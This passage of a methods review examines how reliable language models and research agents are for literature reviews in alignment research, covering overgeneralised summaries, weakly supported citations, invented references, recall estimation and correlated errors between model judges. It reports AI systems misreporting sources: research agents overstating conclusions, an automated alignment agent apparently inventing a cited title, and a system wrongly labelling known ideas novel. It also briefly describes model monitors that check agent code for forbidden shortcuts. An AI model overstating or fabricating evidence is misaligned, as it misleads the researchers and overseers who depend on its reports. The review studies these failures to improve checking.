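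The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained a generalised conclusion. One prompt only asked for a summary, while the other also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
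| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to generalise conclusions, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Across all the abstracts, the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with ones that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

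One of the trials tested dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people. The paper concluded that two specified weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, without affecting body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and didn't mention the dose or duration.

Some of the counted changes are much milder. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" in a summary of a coffee study counted as overgeneralisation, since the present tense implies that the result holds beyond the people studied. Machine-learning abstracts often use the present tense, so these rates may not carry over to alignment. But a summary can drop "in a 7-billion-parameter model" as easily as "over 26 weeks", and the omission changes the claim just as much.

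All the models in that study are now old. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 in November 2025, with more encouraging results. It found no significant difference between the models' summaries and those of experts. However, the models summarised only one document, a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation, which is too little to rule out a moderate difference.

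A summary that is faithful to a paper's abstract can still overstate the paper's findings. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A paper on reward hacking may well mention only in its discussion that the effect disappeared in a larger model.

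### Drafting a whole review

In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI models hosted by their university on both screening and drafting by repeating two published liver-disease reviews. The screening came close to the human reviewers' work, finding 93% of the relevant papers for one review and 86% for the other, with specificities of 96% and 99%. The reported confidence intervals fit 13 of 14 and 19 of 22 papers, so the 93% and 86% rest on few papers. Screening took three and two hours, compared with an estimated 62 and 30 by hand.

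The team then gave a model with retrieval the included articles and had it write ten drafts of each review. A second model scored the drafts against PRISMA, a standard checklist of what a systematic review should report:

| Section | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 100% | 100% |
| Introduction | 91% | 91% |
| Methods | 74% | 80% |
| Results | 68% | 75% |
| Discussion | 52% | 65% |
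| Abstract | 59% | 55% |

The results sections gave wrong sample sizes, effect estimates and confidence intervals, left out important outcomes, and in several cases reported findings that did not exist. The discussion sections then interpreted these wrong results. Extracting the tables and figures into separate files beforehand did not help.

One person's scores for ten of the drafts closely matched the model's. But PRISMA mainly covers whether a review reports the expected items, so a good score is weak evidence that the review's numbers are right. The team also did not test the leading public models, which may do better. A synthesis of reward-hacking experiments would also require extracting data from tables, since the rates for each model and condition usually appear there.

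### Audits of research agents

Research agents usually cite working links to pages on the right subject, which makes their reports look more reliable than they are. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program matched each sentence with its citation and fetched the page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the cited claims.

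Other benchmarks give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level tasks, in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The scoring rules probably explain part of the gap. Onweller and colleagues counted uncertain cases as failures. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may have belonged to only some of them.

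Searching more made the citations less accurate. As the limit on tool calls (individual searches or page visits) rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Link quality and topical relevance stayed about the same. Longer searches may also produce longer passages between citations, which the scoring rule would penalise, so the true decline could be smaller. Even so, a researcher who lets an agent search longer to find more papers on reward hacking will probably need to spend more time checking its claims about them.

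A report can also support each sentence but reach a conclusion that the evidence as a whole doesn't justify. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. Their program extracts a report's main conclusions. One agent then searches the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another looks for limits and counter-evidence. A third model compares each conclusion with the two agents' findings and scores it from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The table shows how many conclusions scored at least 3, which the team treats as materially overstated, and at least 4, which it treats as severe. The ranges cover four sets of questions.

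| System | Materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

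In one case, an agent concluded that generating images token by token, the way language models generate text, looked more promising than building on Stable Diffusion. One of the papers it cited reported that people preferred the images from a token-based model. But in a table in the same paper, that model scored lower than a version of Stable Diffusion on another test.

Gemini's reports were the longest and cited two to five times as many documents as the two GPT models' reports. That gives the sceptical agent more places to find counter-evidence. But within each system, reports that cited more documents were hardly more overstated than the rest, so the number of documents alone doesn't explain Gemini's result. The team also suggests that agents overstate less when they read more of what they cite, but Luna had one of the two best scores even though, as the team notes, it opened only 19%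 of the pages it cited.

The method searches only the documents that a report cites. If an agent never cites the paper in which larger models did not tamper with the tests, its conclusion about test tampering can still get a perfect score. The table therefore covers counter-evidence that an agent cited but played down, but not contrary work that it left out.

### Overstated precedents

Overstatement can also make a new idea look old in a novelty check. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six current systems, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, whether anyone had studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from papers newly accepted at COLM, a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the systems were trained, and Zyskind excluded them from the search.

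When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Most of the other answers described the question as open but presented related work as having already done most of what it asked for. The gap between the two percentages was at least 30 points in all six systems. In a wider comparison of 22 models given the same papers, the more capable models classified the questions more accurately but had larger gaps.

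The cause was usually that the model overstated how closely a real paper addressed the question. In 43 cases, the systems said that a paper they cited answered, or nearly answered, one of the 40 questions, and 34 of these descriptions were wrong. In a second set of unstudied questions, Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, and the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%.

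A researcher who proposes testing whether read-only files prevent reward hacking could therefore be told that the idea is "substantially studied" because someone has measured how often models edit tests. Telling the model to begin with its judgment raised the share of plain answers only from 52% to 63% when all six systems read the same papers. Zyskind achieved a much larger gain by assembling the answer from the yes-or-no judgment and a separate check of each cited paper, which raised Astra's share from 8% to 95% with the papers it had originally found.

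### Invented references in published papers

Models now also read papers whose reference lists other models helped to write. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched large indexes for the titles of 111 million references from four collections of papers. Typing errors and gaps in the indexes had always left some references unmatched, so the team counted only the increase in unmatched references over the level before language models came into wide use. By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central (a medical archive), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology preprints) and 1.91% on SSRN (mostly social science). The team estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

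arXiv papers in the study had about 30 references each, so 0.39% is roughly one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. They were spread thinly over many papers instead of being concentrated in a few bad ones. arXiv's moderators let through an estimated 79%. Of those in bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% survived into the published version.

An audit in *The Lancet* found much lower rates. According to Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, the audit found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The PubMed Central rate from Zhao and colleagues works out to about one invented reference for every seven papers. The *Lancet* audit verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which invented references often lack, so its count is probably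 too low. The estimate from Zhao and colleagues may be too high, since the increase could include real works missing from the indexes. Both audits show the rate rising quickly.

Counts from conferences close to alignment show the same trend. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that the company GPTZero found in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at SIGCSE, a computing education conference, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

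A reference that lists a familiar author may still be invented. When an invented reference listed a real researcher, that person tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than researchers listed in comparable real references. An invented paper on reward hacking would probably list someone well known in alignment.

### Retracted, superseded and contested results

A citation can be real and accurate and still mislead if the result no longer stands. A journal that retracts a paper puts a notice on its own site, but copies elsewhere may not show it. arXiv authors can withdraw a paper, yet its earlier versions stay online. On LessWrong, the only sign of a mistake may be a comment under the post. A model that answers from memory or from an outdated collection will miss later retractions and corrections. The version of OpenScholar in the benchmark tests, for instance, used a main collection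 that ended in January 2023.

Alignment results can also go out of date without anyone retracting them. A 2024 paper may correctly report that the models of its day could not recognise when researchers were testing them. A summary that changes "could not" to "cannot" turns this old measurement into a false claim about current models. A careful synthesis gives the model and the date with every result about what models can do.

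A model summarising contested results may present an open question as settled. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* describes a case in which GPT-5 was asked whether an operation on the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy. GPT-5 acknowledged that there were no randomised trials, but answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". It also sometimes confused evidence that a treatment doesn't work with a lack of evidence. The same mistake in alignment research would be to confuse "monitors fail to catch test tampering" with "nobody has tested whether monitors catch it".

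*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence and show contradictions. A reader could then see that two papers on test tampering disagree, and check whether they used different models or different file permissions.

### Checks that catch each error

No single check catches all four errors:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
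|---|---|---|
| Open the link | Dead links and placeholders | A real page under an invented title |
| Match the title and authors | Invented references | A real paper cited for the wrong claim |
| Read the cited passage | Unsupported citations and overgeneralisation | Contrary work published elsewhere |
| Search for critics, replications and retractions | Omitted contrary work and results that no longer stand | Criticism that the search can't find |

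Researchers often rely on matching titles to check references. *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight researchers who use AI for writing. One described pasting each title into Google Scholar. Participants also reported that citations sometimes moved to a different claim when a model rewrote their text, so it is worth rereading the cited passages after the last revision.

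Several programs match titles automatically. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 33 to be invented or otherwise faulty. The rates below follow from their counts:

| Tool | Faulty references caught | Sound references accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 49% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 52% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 61% |
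| HalRef | 73% | 25% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 72% |

At these rates, false alarms would far outnumber correct detections in ordinary use. If 4 of 1,000 references are invented, about the rate on arXiv in August 2025, RefChecker would probably catch all four but also flag some 500 real ones. The test documents may have been harder than average, but *Testing Our Foundations* ran into a similar problem when it checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 30 as invented. Alignment reviews would probably produce even more false alarms, because the databases behind these tools hold few forum posts.

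Automatic checks of whether a source supports a claim work better, provided the checker can read the full text. Wu and colleagues asked models whether a paper supported a claim. When the models were given the paper's address through the ordinary web interfaces, 12% to 18% of queries failed, compared with 1% to 3% when they were given the full text.

Checking many claims at once also increases errors. GPT-5 failed 12% of queries with three claims and 72% of those with ten. A query failed if any verdict was wrong, so longer queries would fail more often even if the error rate per claim stayed the same. But if the errors were independent, these figures imply that the rate per claim rose from about 4% to 12%.

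The best evidence on newer models comes from Zyskind's separate paper checks, in which three systems checked their own claims that a paper nearly answered a question. The questions were built from published papers. The systems rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. If this carried over to a synthesis with 100 cited claims, 20 of them wrong, the check would flag about 17 of the wrong claims and 5 of the correct ones. A person would then read about 22 passages instead of 100, and about three wrong claims would go unflagged.

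None of these tests measures how well a tool finds criticism that a synthesis leaves out. To find it, a reader can check later papers that cite the main result, read the comments if the result is in a forum post, and search separately for failed replications. For the claim about test tampering, this would mean searching for experiments in which models could have edited their tests but did not.

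## Estimating how much a search has missed

Nobody has a complete list of alignment papers, so anyone who surveys the work on reward hacking has to estimate how much the survey missed. Reviewers in other fields use four methods. They check whether the search found papers they already know, compare the results of two searches, reread a sample of rejected papers, or apply a statistical rule for when to stop reading.

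### Looking for known papers

The simplest method is to collect some relevant papers in advance, hide them from whoever designs the search, and count how many the search finds. If it finds 80 of 100, its estimated recall is 80%.

*A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate a query's sensitivity. The reviewer gathers known papers from varied sources, avoiding the databases that the search will use, and looks up each paper in the database being searched. The reviewer sets aside any that the database lacks, because no query could have found them there, but they still count as misses for the survey as a whole. The sensitivity estimate is the share of the remaining papers that the query returns. Reviewers almost never report doing this. Lagisz and colleagues sampled 100 systematic reviews and 100 Cochrane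 protocols from 2022, and found one review and one protocol that mentioned such a test.

A small set of known papers gives a very rough estimate. If a search finds 18 of 20, its true recall could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If it finds 90 of 100, the range narrows to 82–95%. There is no agreed size for the set, but *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, a study of medical search filters, suggests about 100.

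A larger problem is that experts tend to name well-known papers, which are the easiest to find. Suppose there are 200 relevant papers on reward hacking. A search finds 95% of the 50 well-known ones and 60% of the 150 obscure ones, so its recall is 69%. If experts name 36 well-known papers and 4 obscure ones, the search will find about 37 of the 40, and its estimated recall will be 92%.

In *Modular literature review*, a health policy project, an expert panel suggested studies that the review might have missed, but all of them were already included. The team then ran 29 extra searches and found four records that the review had probably missed. One had an abstract that left out the outcomes of interest, and a screener had wrongly rejected another.

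The estimate can also depend on where the known papers come from. *Identifying nurse staffing research in Medline* tested one narrow search on three sets of known papers and reported recalls of 51%, 83% and 47%. The 83% came from a set of only six papers, so much of this variation may be due to chance.

Reading a few small sources in full, such as every paper at one workshop and every Alignment Forum post from a randomly chosen month, would give a better set for alignment because it would turn up relevant work whether or not anyone remembers it. Lagisz and colleagues also suggest revising the query when it misses known papers. This improves the search, but the revised query will do well on the papers used to revise it, so the reviewer should keep a separate set for the final score.

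### Comparing two searches

Suppose one search finds 120 relevant papers on reward hacking, another finds 90, and 60 papers appear in both lists. The second search found half of the first search's papers. If it also found half of all the relevant papers, then its 90 papers are half of the total, which must be 180:

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 120 × 90 / 60 = 180.

Together the searches found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different papers, or 83% of the estimated total.

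Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use it to find gaps in disease records. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version by Chapman that still works when the lists don't overlap at all:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

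Here it gives 179.5, nearly the same answer. Even if every assumption holds, chance alone leaves a plausible range of about 160 to 200 for the total.

*Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists* lists the assumptions. For papers, they mean that no new relevant papers appear between the searches, that the reviewer correctly matches duplicates, that the searches are independent, and that each search is equally likely to find any relevant paper. The last two rarely hold, because papers that use the standard terms are easier for almost any search to find. The table shows how this could produce the same counts as before:

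| Papers on reward hacking | Total | Found by first search | Found by second search | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Unusual terms | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| All | 300 | 120 | 90 | 60 |

The reviewer sees only the counts of 120, 90 and 60, and again estimates recall at 83%. The true recall is 150 out of 300, or 50%.

A shared index causes the same error. If both searches use Semantic Scholar and it lacks 120 of the 300 papers, the estimate of 180 may be right for Semantic Scholar, but recall is still 50%. A shared language model is also a problem, since a model that leaves "specification gaming" out of one query may well leave it out of the next. Running the same agent twice therefore doesn't give two independent searches, even if the lists look quite different.

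Conversely, the formula overestimates the total when the searches cover different places. If one search finds 120 arXiv papers, another finds 90 forum posts, and only 3 works appear in both, the formula gives a total of 3,600. Reviewers should therefore estimate papers and forum posts separately. Within each group, they should make the searches as different as possible, for instance by comparing a keyword search with citation chasing in another index. The resulting recall is still best read as an upper limit.

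The results of two searches can't show whether the searches are independent, because they provide only three counts (papers found by the first search alone, by the second alone, and by both), and estimating the total and each search's recall uses all three. Three searches provide seven counts, enough to model some of the dependence, but the estimate then varies with the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a medical review for which one model estimated 82 missing articles and another estimated 127.

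### Sampling the rejected papers

Suppose a language model has screened a long list of candidates, keeping 190 relevant papers and rejecting 9,000 others. A person reads a random sample of 300 rejects and finds nothing relevant. That sounds reassuring, but if 1% of the rejects were relevant, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

So the reader can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1%. (A handy shortcut is that finding none in *n* papers puts the upper limit at about 3/*n*.) One percent of 9,000 is 90 papers, so the 190 could be only 68% of the relevant papers among the candidates:

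190 / (190 + 90) = 0.68.

Recall may well be much higher, but this sample can't show it. The table gives the number of rejects someone would have to read, without finding a relevant one, to show a given recall with 95% confidence.

| Recall | Rejects to read |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 320 |
| 80% | About 540 |
| 90% | About 1,150 |
| 95% | About 2,150 |

These figures assume that the reader recognises every relevant paper. Single reviewers in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial missed about 13% of relevant abstracts. At that rate, the figure of 90 papers rises to about 104, and recall could be as low as 65%.

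The sample also covers only the screening stage, not losses in collection or search.

### When to stop reading a ranked list

With active learning, the reviewer has to decide how far down the ranked list to read. Many reviewers stop after a long run of irrelevant papers, or don't say how they decided. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found that, of 96 reviews that had excluded papers automatically, 57 didn't state their stopping rule.

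Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, published a rule based on the same reasoning as the sample of rejects. The reviewer chooses a target recall τ, such as 95%, and reads down the ranked list for a while, finding *r* relevant papers. The reviewer then starts reading the remaining *N* papers in random order. After *n* of these, *k* of which are relevant, the reviewer calculates

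*K* = ⌊(*r* + *k*) / τ − *r* + 1⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. *K* is the smallest number of relevant papers that could have been among the *N* if recall is still below the target. The reviewer then works out the chance of drawing *k* or fewer relevant papers in *n* random draws if *K* of the *N* were relevant. (This follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement.) For 95% confidence, the reviewer stops once that chance is below 5%.

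With 190 relevant papers found, 9,000 left and a target of 95%, *K* is 11, and the reviewer can stop after about 2,150 more papers if none is relevant. If one is relevant, the number rises to about 3,050.

Another version of the rule skips the random sample and treats the most recently read stretch of the ranked list as if it were one. This should be cautious, because papers near the top of the list are more likely to be relevant than those left unread. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested both versions on 17 medical and 4 computer-science datasets, with 100 runs on each and a target of 95% recall:

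| Rule | Runs that missed the target | Average reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical rule, ranked list | 0.95% | 17% |
| Statistical rule, random sample | 3.29% | 15% |
| Stop after 50 irrelevant papers in a row | 39% | 41% |

(*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) gives the 0.95% as 0.59%, apparently by swapping two digits.)

Reviewers who stop screening after 50 irrelevant papers can miss many relevant ones. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* that the fifth percentile of recall under this rule was as low as 53%. They argue that a stopping rule should let reviewers set a target recall and report how confident they can be of having reached it, without needing any setting that depends on already knowing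 the answer. Stopping after 50 fails the last requirement because nobody can know beforehand whether 50 is enough.

The statistical rule saves little reading when relevant papers are rare. One of the computer-science datasets had 47 relevant papers among 5,999. After the reviewer had found 45 of them, 5,029 papers remained, and the rule required evidence that fewer than three of these were relevant. By the formula, that would take a random sample of about 3,200 of them that contained no relevant papers. A survey of a small alignment topic, such as control, would have the same problem.

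Some newer rules end the reading once the answer to the review's question seems settled, whatever the recall. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, tested such rules on 135 results from reviews of medical tests. One rule stops when the 95% confidence interval for a test's accuracy lies entirely above or below a chosen threshold. For sensitivity, it saved 74% of the reading and gave the same verdict as the full evidence 93% of the time, after finding only 42% of the relevant studies. However, an older rule that stops when new relevant studies become rare saved 75% of the reading and gave the same verdict 98% of the time.

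A rule of this kind could suit a narrow question with a numerical answer, such as whether models tamper with tests in more than 10% of tasks, but it wouldn't suit a novelty check or a survey that claims to list the work on reward hacking.

### Why agreement between two models is weak evidence

Having a second language model check the first saves labour, but the two can agree because they make the same mistakes. When the only options are to include or exclude a paper, two models that are both wrong about it always agree. The models that checked Silva's safety labels agreed on nearly every paper, but this alone doesn't show that they were reliable.

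Suppose each of two models is wrong about 10% of papers. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of papers, and about 1% of those shared answers are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, they agree more often, on 89% of papers, but about 5% of those shared answers are wrong.

The 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that *k* models are worth is roughly

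*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and two such models would be worth 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. The same is true of deciding what counts as alignment research.

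Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

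Majority votes have the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Huotala and colleagues found that the models they tested for screening mostly agreed with one another while missing about half of the relevant papers. A second model could therefore repeat the first model's wrong rejections and seem to confirm them. Scoring one model against another's labels can also inflate the score. Kim and colleagues found that this overrates models less accurate than the one supplying the labels, because mistakes they share with it count as correct.

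Disagreement between models is more useful, since at least one of them must be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of screening in software engineering, recommends sending every disagreement to a person and also checking a sample of the unanimous decisions. Without that sample, nobody would see the errors that the models share.

### A validation plan for an alignment survey

A small team could check a survey of reward hacking with four samples:

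| Sample | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for a pilot | 50–100 | Whether people can apply the definition consistently |
| Known works, held back | About 100 | Recall of the whole process |
| Random rejects | About 550 | The most that screening could have missed |
| Random kept papers | 100 | Precision |

The pilot comes first. Two people label the same candidates, discuss where they disagree, and rewrite the definition before the model screens anything.

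Someone who isn't designing the search should collect the known works, mostly by reading small sources in full. The set should include forum posts and company reports as well as papers, and the team should score each type separately. The number of known works missing from the final list reflects the combined losses from collection, search and screening. The team can also estimate recall by comparing two very different searches, but should treat the result as an upper limit.

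Two people should independently label every paper in the samples of rejects and kept papers, without seeing the model's answers, and a third should settle disagreements. At 0.9 minutes per abstract, the 550 rejects would take each labeler about eight hours. Forum posts without an abstract would take longer.

The team should decide beforehand what share of relevant papers it is willing to miss. Madeyski and colleagues suggest, as an example, requiring the lower confidence limit for recall to be above 80%. If screening has found 190 relevant papers and rejected 9,000, a sample of 550 rejects with no relevant papers in it would just meet that standard for screening. If the sample contains one relevant paper, the team would have to read about 840 rejects in total, without finding another, to meet the standard. If it contains several, the team should look for what they have in common, revise the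 rules, screen again and draw a new sample.

Madeyski and colleagues advise against confidence intervals based on the binomial distribution, because abstracts in a collection aren't independent. They recommend repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the validation sample instead. That doesn't work when the sample of rejects contains no relevant papers, because every smaller sample will also contain none, so the estimated miss rate will always be zero. The hypergeometric calculation avoids both problems and requires only that the team draws the rejects at random from a fixed list.

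The published survey should give the counts behind every percentage, so that readers can recalculate them:

- the definition, the search dates, the indexes, the model and the prompts
- how many known works the team held back, where they came from, and how many reached the final list
- how many relevant papers each search found and how many both found
- how many rejects the team read, how many were relevant, and the lowest recall consistent with that result
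- how often the two people agreed before discussion, with kappa and the share of papers they marked relevant
- how many papers the model failed to classify and what happened to them

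## Literature review inside automated alignment research

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction. When it searches for work on a topic such as reward hacking, it decides what to do with the results instead of leaving that to a person. A mistake in its literature review can therefore shape an experiment before anyone has looked at the sources.

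*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a review. The agents it describes train language models to stop ten kinds of misbehavior, including reward hacking, deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

### How the agents build a shared survey

Each run deals with one kind of misbehaviour. Before any experiment, four "librarian" agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the web and read papers. One covers safety training in general, one covers methods for the particular misbehaviour, one covers its causes and how researchers measure it, and one covers recent related work. They add their findings to a shared survey, and each reads the existing entries first to avoid duplicates.

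Five researcher agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then read the survey and work in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent searches the web again, chooses a training method and trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result to a forum that the other four can read. The researcher agents can also add to the survey at any time.

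A survey entry is a short guide to reproducing one method. An agent working on sycophancy added this one during a run:

| Field | Content, shortened |
|---|---|
| Method | Self-distillation for continual learning |
| Category and relevance | "Mechanism", high |
| Summary | A teacher close to the original model helps a student model keep its general abilities |
| Intuition | Models forget when training moves them far from where they started |
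| Core mechanism | The student writes answers and the teacher scores every token |
| Recipe | Four steps, with settings such as the learning rate |
| Applicability | Small models that lose general ability when training changes one behaviour |
| Source | Two preprints and an article from the company Thinking Machines Lab |

The recipe uses prompts in which a user pressures the model, but its sources are about how models forget old skills while learning new ones, so the agent evidently adapted the method to its own problem. Chen and colleagues print an abridged version of the recipe, and that version doesn't mark which steps come from the sources and which the agent added.

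Before training, the agent must also write a "mini-paper" that explains its method and cites at least five earlier works. The system then locks the text, so the agent can't rewrite its reasons after seeing the result.

### What the survey added

Chen and colleagues measure how much of the possible safety gain a method achieves. On one benchmark this is

share achieved = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

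where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.7 achieves 25% of the possible gain. The overall figure is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve any one of them scores zero.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the team reran the sycophancy task with some parts removed. The table gives the best score among the first 150 methods:

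| Setup | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| Everything available | 23.3% |
| No forum | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a survey written beforehand | 29.4% |
| No internet and no survey | 20.7% |

Without internet access, removing the survey lowered the result from 29.4% to 20.7%. When the agents had a survey, removing internet access did no detectable harm. Their result was six points higher without it, a difference about as large as the gain from the forum. Chance is a more likely explanation for this than harm from internet access, because each row in the table is a single run and the team found that repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than the gaps in the table.

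Confirming the survey's benefit would take many more runs. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 9 points, for example, the team would need roughly 18 runs of each setup for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.7 points. Even then, the comparison would show only what a survey adds to the agents' existing knowledge, because Claude Opus 4.8 had probably learned much of the published work on sycophancy in training.

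### Whether anyone checked the sources

The gain doesn't directly measure the survey's accuracy, and Chen and colleagues don't describe testing it. They don't report how many relevant papers the librarians missed or how many entries misdescribe a source. The team couldn't estimate how many papers were missed from the overlap between the librarians' lists, because each librarian covered a different area.

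The study also describes no check of the citations in the mini-papers. One monitor, itself a language model, reads an agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, and another rejects a mini-paper if the code does something materially different from what the mini-paper describes. A mini-paper can pass both while misreporting every work it cites. The 1,601 methods have at least five citations each, so the monitors leave over 8,000 citations unchecked. By contrast, a second expert reviewed each human proposal in the study, including how well it was grounded in the work it cited.

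The printed examples contain at least one faulty reference. A human proposal and an agent's mini-paper on deception link to the same preprint, but the human cites it as "Bias-augmented consistency training" (Chua et al., 2024) and the agent as "Behavioural Consistency Training" (Chua and Evans, 2025). The preprint's number dates it to March 2024, which fits the human's citation. The agent described the technique correctly but apparently invented the title.

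Another mini-paper cites "Bowman et al. (2022)", without a title, as motivation for training general dispositions. The only 2022 Bowman paper in Chen and colleagues' own reference list is about measuring progress in supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check. If the agent meant that paper, it probably doesn't support the claim. Two of the twelve citations in these two mini-papers are doubtful, but the sample is too small to estimate a rate.

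The deception method with the wrong title still achieved 82% of the possible gain, the best result for that misbehaviour, because the agent had understood the technique. Other errors in a literature review can do more harm.

### How a missed paper becomes a false claim of novelty

Experiments cannot show that an idea has already been published, because a method from a 2023 paper works just as well when an agent reinvents it in 2026. If the literature search misses the earlier paper, later tests of the method will not reveal the mistake.

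The AI Scientist, released by the Tokyo company Sakana AI in 2024, was an early system for automating research from idea to finished paper. It searched Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds and labelled an idea novel if it found no clear match. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested it with GPT-4o on twelve ideas. The system labelled all twelve novel, including micro-batching, a known training technique. It also wrote a paper on "e-fold cross-validation", an idea the testers had supplied, but did not cite existing papers on Semantic Scholar that used that exact name.

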